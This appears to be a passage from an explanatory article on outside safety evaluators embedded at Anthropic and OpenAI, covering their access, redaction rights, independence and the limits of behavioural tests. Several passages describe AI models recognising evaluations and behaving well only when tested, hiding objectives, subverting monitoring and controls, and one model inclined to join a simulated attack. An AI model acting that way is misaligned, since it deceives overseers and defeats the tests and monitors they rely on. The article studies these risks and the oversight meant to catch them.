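| Who pays? | METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models | Transluce accepts no payment; OpenAI covers its computing costs, equipment and workspace |
| Who sets the scope? | METR has access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Each agreement limits the subject; METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
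| Who decides on redactions? | Anthropic, within predefined categories | OpenAI can request them; Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and a board committee |
| Can the company stop or delay a report? | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can request a delay, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The article compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. Their access is similar, but unlike a bank regulator, METR can't order the company to do anything.

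Apollo Research has the largest project at OpenAI whose terms are public. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. The team will look at whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it.

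*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the unusual conditions on Apollo's conversations with OpenAI staff. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week, for example, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, such as from activity logs. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement and explain how that limited its conclusions, but could not reveal what the statement was.

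Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Its access includes at least one internal-only model and the models' raw chains of thought. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this is "not comparable" to employee-level access. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

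The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another unreleased model, the published report would not include it. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete version.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down.

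OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have "very narrow scopes", that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees properly, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors (MPR News, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

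Anthropic's arrangement is broader, but the company still decides whether a passage falls into a category it may redact. OpenAI's assessors can take a dispute to a board committee, which is further from the people whose work they are judging. Neither company has given an outsider the final decision.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had reviewed Anthropic's work several times before it began working inside the company. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. On 8 May, METR (2026) published its review of the section making this argument.

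According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers received additional non-public material from Anthropic and also used information from an earlier review. In March, while examining whether the same model might sabotage its developer's work, METR (2026) had also received a copy of Anthropic's report with five passages that the public version left out.

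METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, the wording could have influenced the replies, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

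METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it probably would have disagreed if it had relied only on the report. Its agreement was based on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research.

Because of the review, Anthropic planned to revise the public report, and METR wrote an updated review to cover the expected changes. METR recommended that readers use the original review, which assessed what Anthropic had first written. The risk rating stayed the same, but readers learned that Anthropic's argument for it was weak, which they might not have guessed from the rating.

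In the public version of its next risk report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

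Both phrases are accurate for 1.97, so a fact-checker who had the right number would have found no error in the public version. The difference mattered because Anthropic treats faster AI research as a warning sign. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

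METR published its own assessment of the speed-up on the same day, 5 November. Its staff had interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty was large, and they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

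The public can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

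METR said Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", which is broader than the predefined categories in the October announcement. The work began on 12 August, two months before that announcement, so the older terms may explain the difference. Future reports will show how narrow the new categories are in practice.

Anthropic's formal powers over a review are a poor guide to how much it removes. It had the right to block a review, published on 20 October, of another section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. They had based that review on a single internal document. The November team had seen data that competitors would want, so Anthropic had more to remove. Reviewers with deeper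 access can therefore reach a better-informed verdict but publish less of the evidence for it.

### Independence and scarce expertise

An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to be gentle with it. METR avoids the most obvious financial conflict by taking no payment from Anthropic, and it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. But METR can't do this work without access to a developer's systems, which the developer can still end or narrow.

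Personal ties are harder to remove. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. He says that METR lacks the staff and authority for the job, and that accountants with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

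The May review is evidence against the strongest version of this criticism, since METR publicly told Anthropic that its evidence was inadequate and that it had miscounted its own survey. But one critical review can't show what METR would do if a finding threatened a major launch, or which findings never reached the public because employees were reluctant to talk.

Outside evaluators are short of people. METR's autumn assessment used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for just over eleven weeks, or about 28 weeks of one person's work. Anthropic's more than 5,000 employees do that much work in roughly a quarter of an hour. Evaluators don't need as many people as the company, but a team this small has to choose carefully what to examine, and METR now has to find staff for its work on OpenAI as well.

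Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out in October that access is of limited use without relevant expertise, and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. EconoTimes reports that she also warned against testing a model without the software around it. A weaker model with better tools can outperform a stronger one, so an evaluator who tests only the model could underestimate what an agent can do.

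A company can also choose which questions outsiders answer. For example, if Apollo found that training doesn't reward subversion, OpenAI could describe this as an independent check on its safety, even though Apollo had not examined protection against theft or biological misuse. A report that lists what the evaluators didn't examine makes such overstatement easier to spot.

### Tests that cannot prove the claim

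Even a fully independent team may not be able to show that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that watching what a model does can't settle the question, because a model that hides an objective during a test can behave exactly like a model that has none.

Imagine that an evaluator initially puts the chance of a hidden objective at 10%. The test never flags a harmless model, and it detects a hidden objective with probability d. If the model passes, the chance becomes:

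0.10 × (1 − d) / (0.10 × (1 − d) + 0.90)

If a model has a 10% chance of having a problem and a test would catch that problem 95% of the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If the model recognises the test and always behaves well during it, the test can't catch the problem and the chance stays at 10%. Evaluators usually don't know how likely a test is to catch the problem, so they can't tell whether a pass is very reassuring or worthless.

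Charnock and colleagues cite research finding that the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 wrote about being evaluated rose from 2% to more than 20% during one stage of training. They also describe an Anthropic model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, although Anthropic's automated alignment tests had not detected severe misalignment in it.

Evidence from inside a model could help. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Those figures come from particular scenarios, so they don't measure how likely probes are to detect a hidden objective that nobody has thought to look for. Seth and Sankarapu don't think the technique is ready to settle the question by itself. They propose adding probes,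 and comparisons of a model before and after training, to existing voluntary tests.

They also compare the access that a law's claims seem to require with the access that evaluators can routinely get, and call the difference the "audit gap". Of the seven laws and policies they examine most closely, only SB 53 gets their worst rating. That rating is partly a matter of judgement, because SB 53 requires developers to describe and summarise their assessments but does not require them to prove that a model has no hidden objective. The ratings are also based on the access that was usual in 2024 and 2025, before either company had an embedded team.

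### What an audit duty would change

Charnock and colleagues accept that today's arrangements are voluntary and incomplete, but think the problems are manageable. They say companies and evaluators can agree in advance on independence, access and publication, and demand for the work should attract more people to it. Transluce will document the conditions of its assessment using a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, so readers can compare them with those of other assessments. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent.

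Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to undergo annual audits starting in 2028, so they will no longer be able to refuse outside scrutiny altogether. The requirement should also create steady demand for auditors, which could ease the shortage.

The audits will be narrower than METR's work at Anthropic. An auditor will check whether the developer followed the law's rules, not whether the model is safe or the framework's thresholds are sensible. If the framework contains only vague promises, the auditor may have no breach to find.

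An Illinois developer will also choose its own auditor, and it could hire a different one after a bad report unless regulators or lawmakers restrict such changes before 2028. National banks in the United States pay for their federal supervision too, through fees, but they can't choose their examiners or replace one who is too strict.
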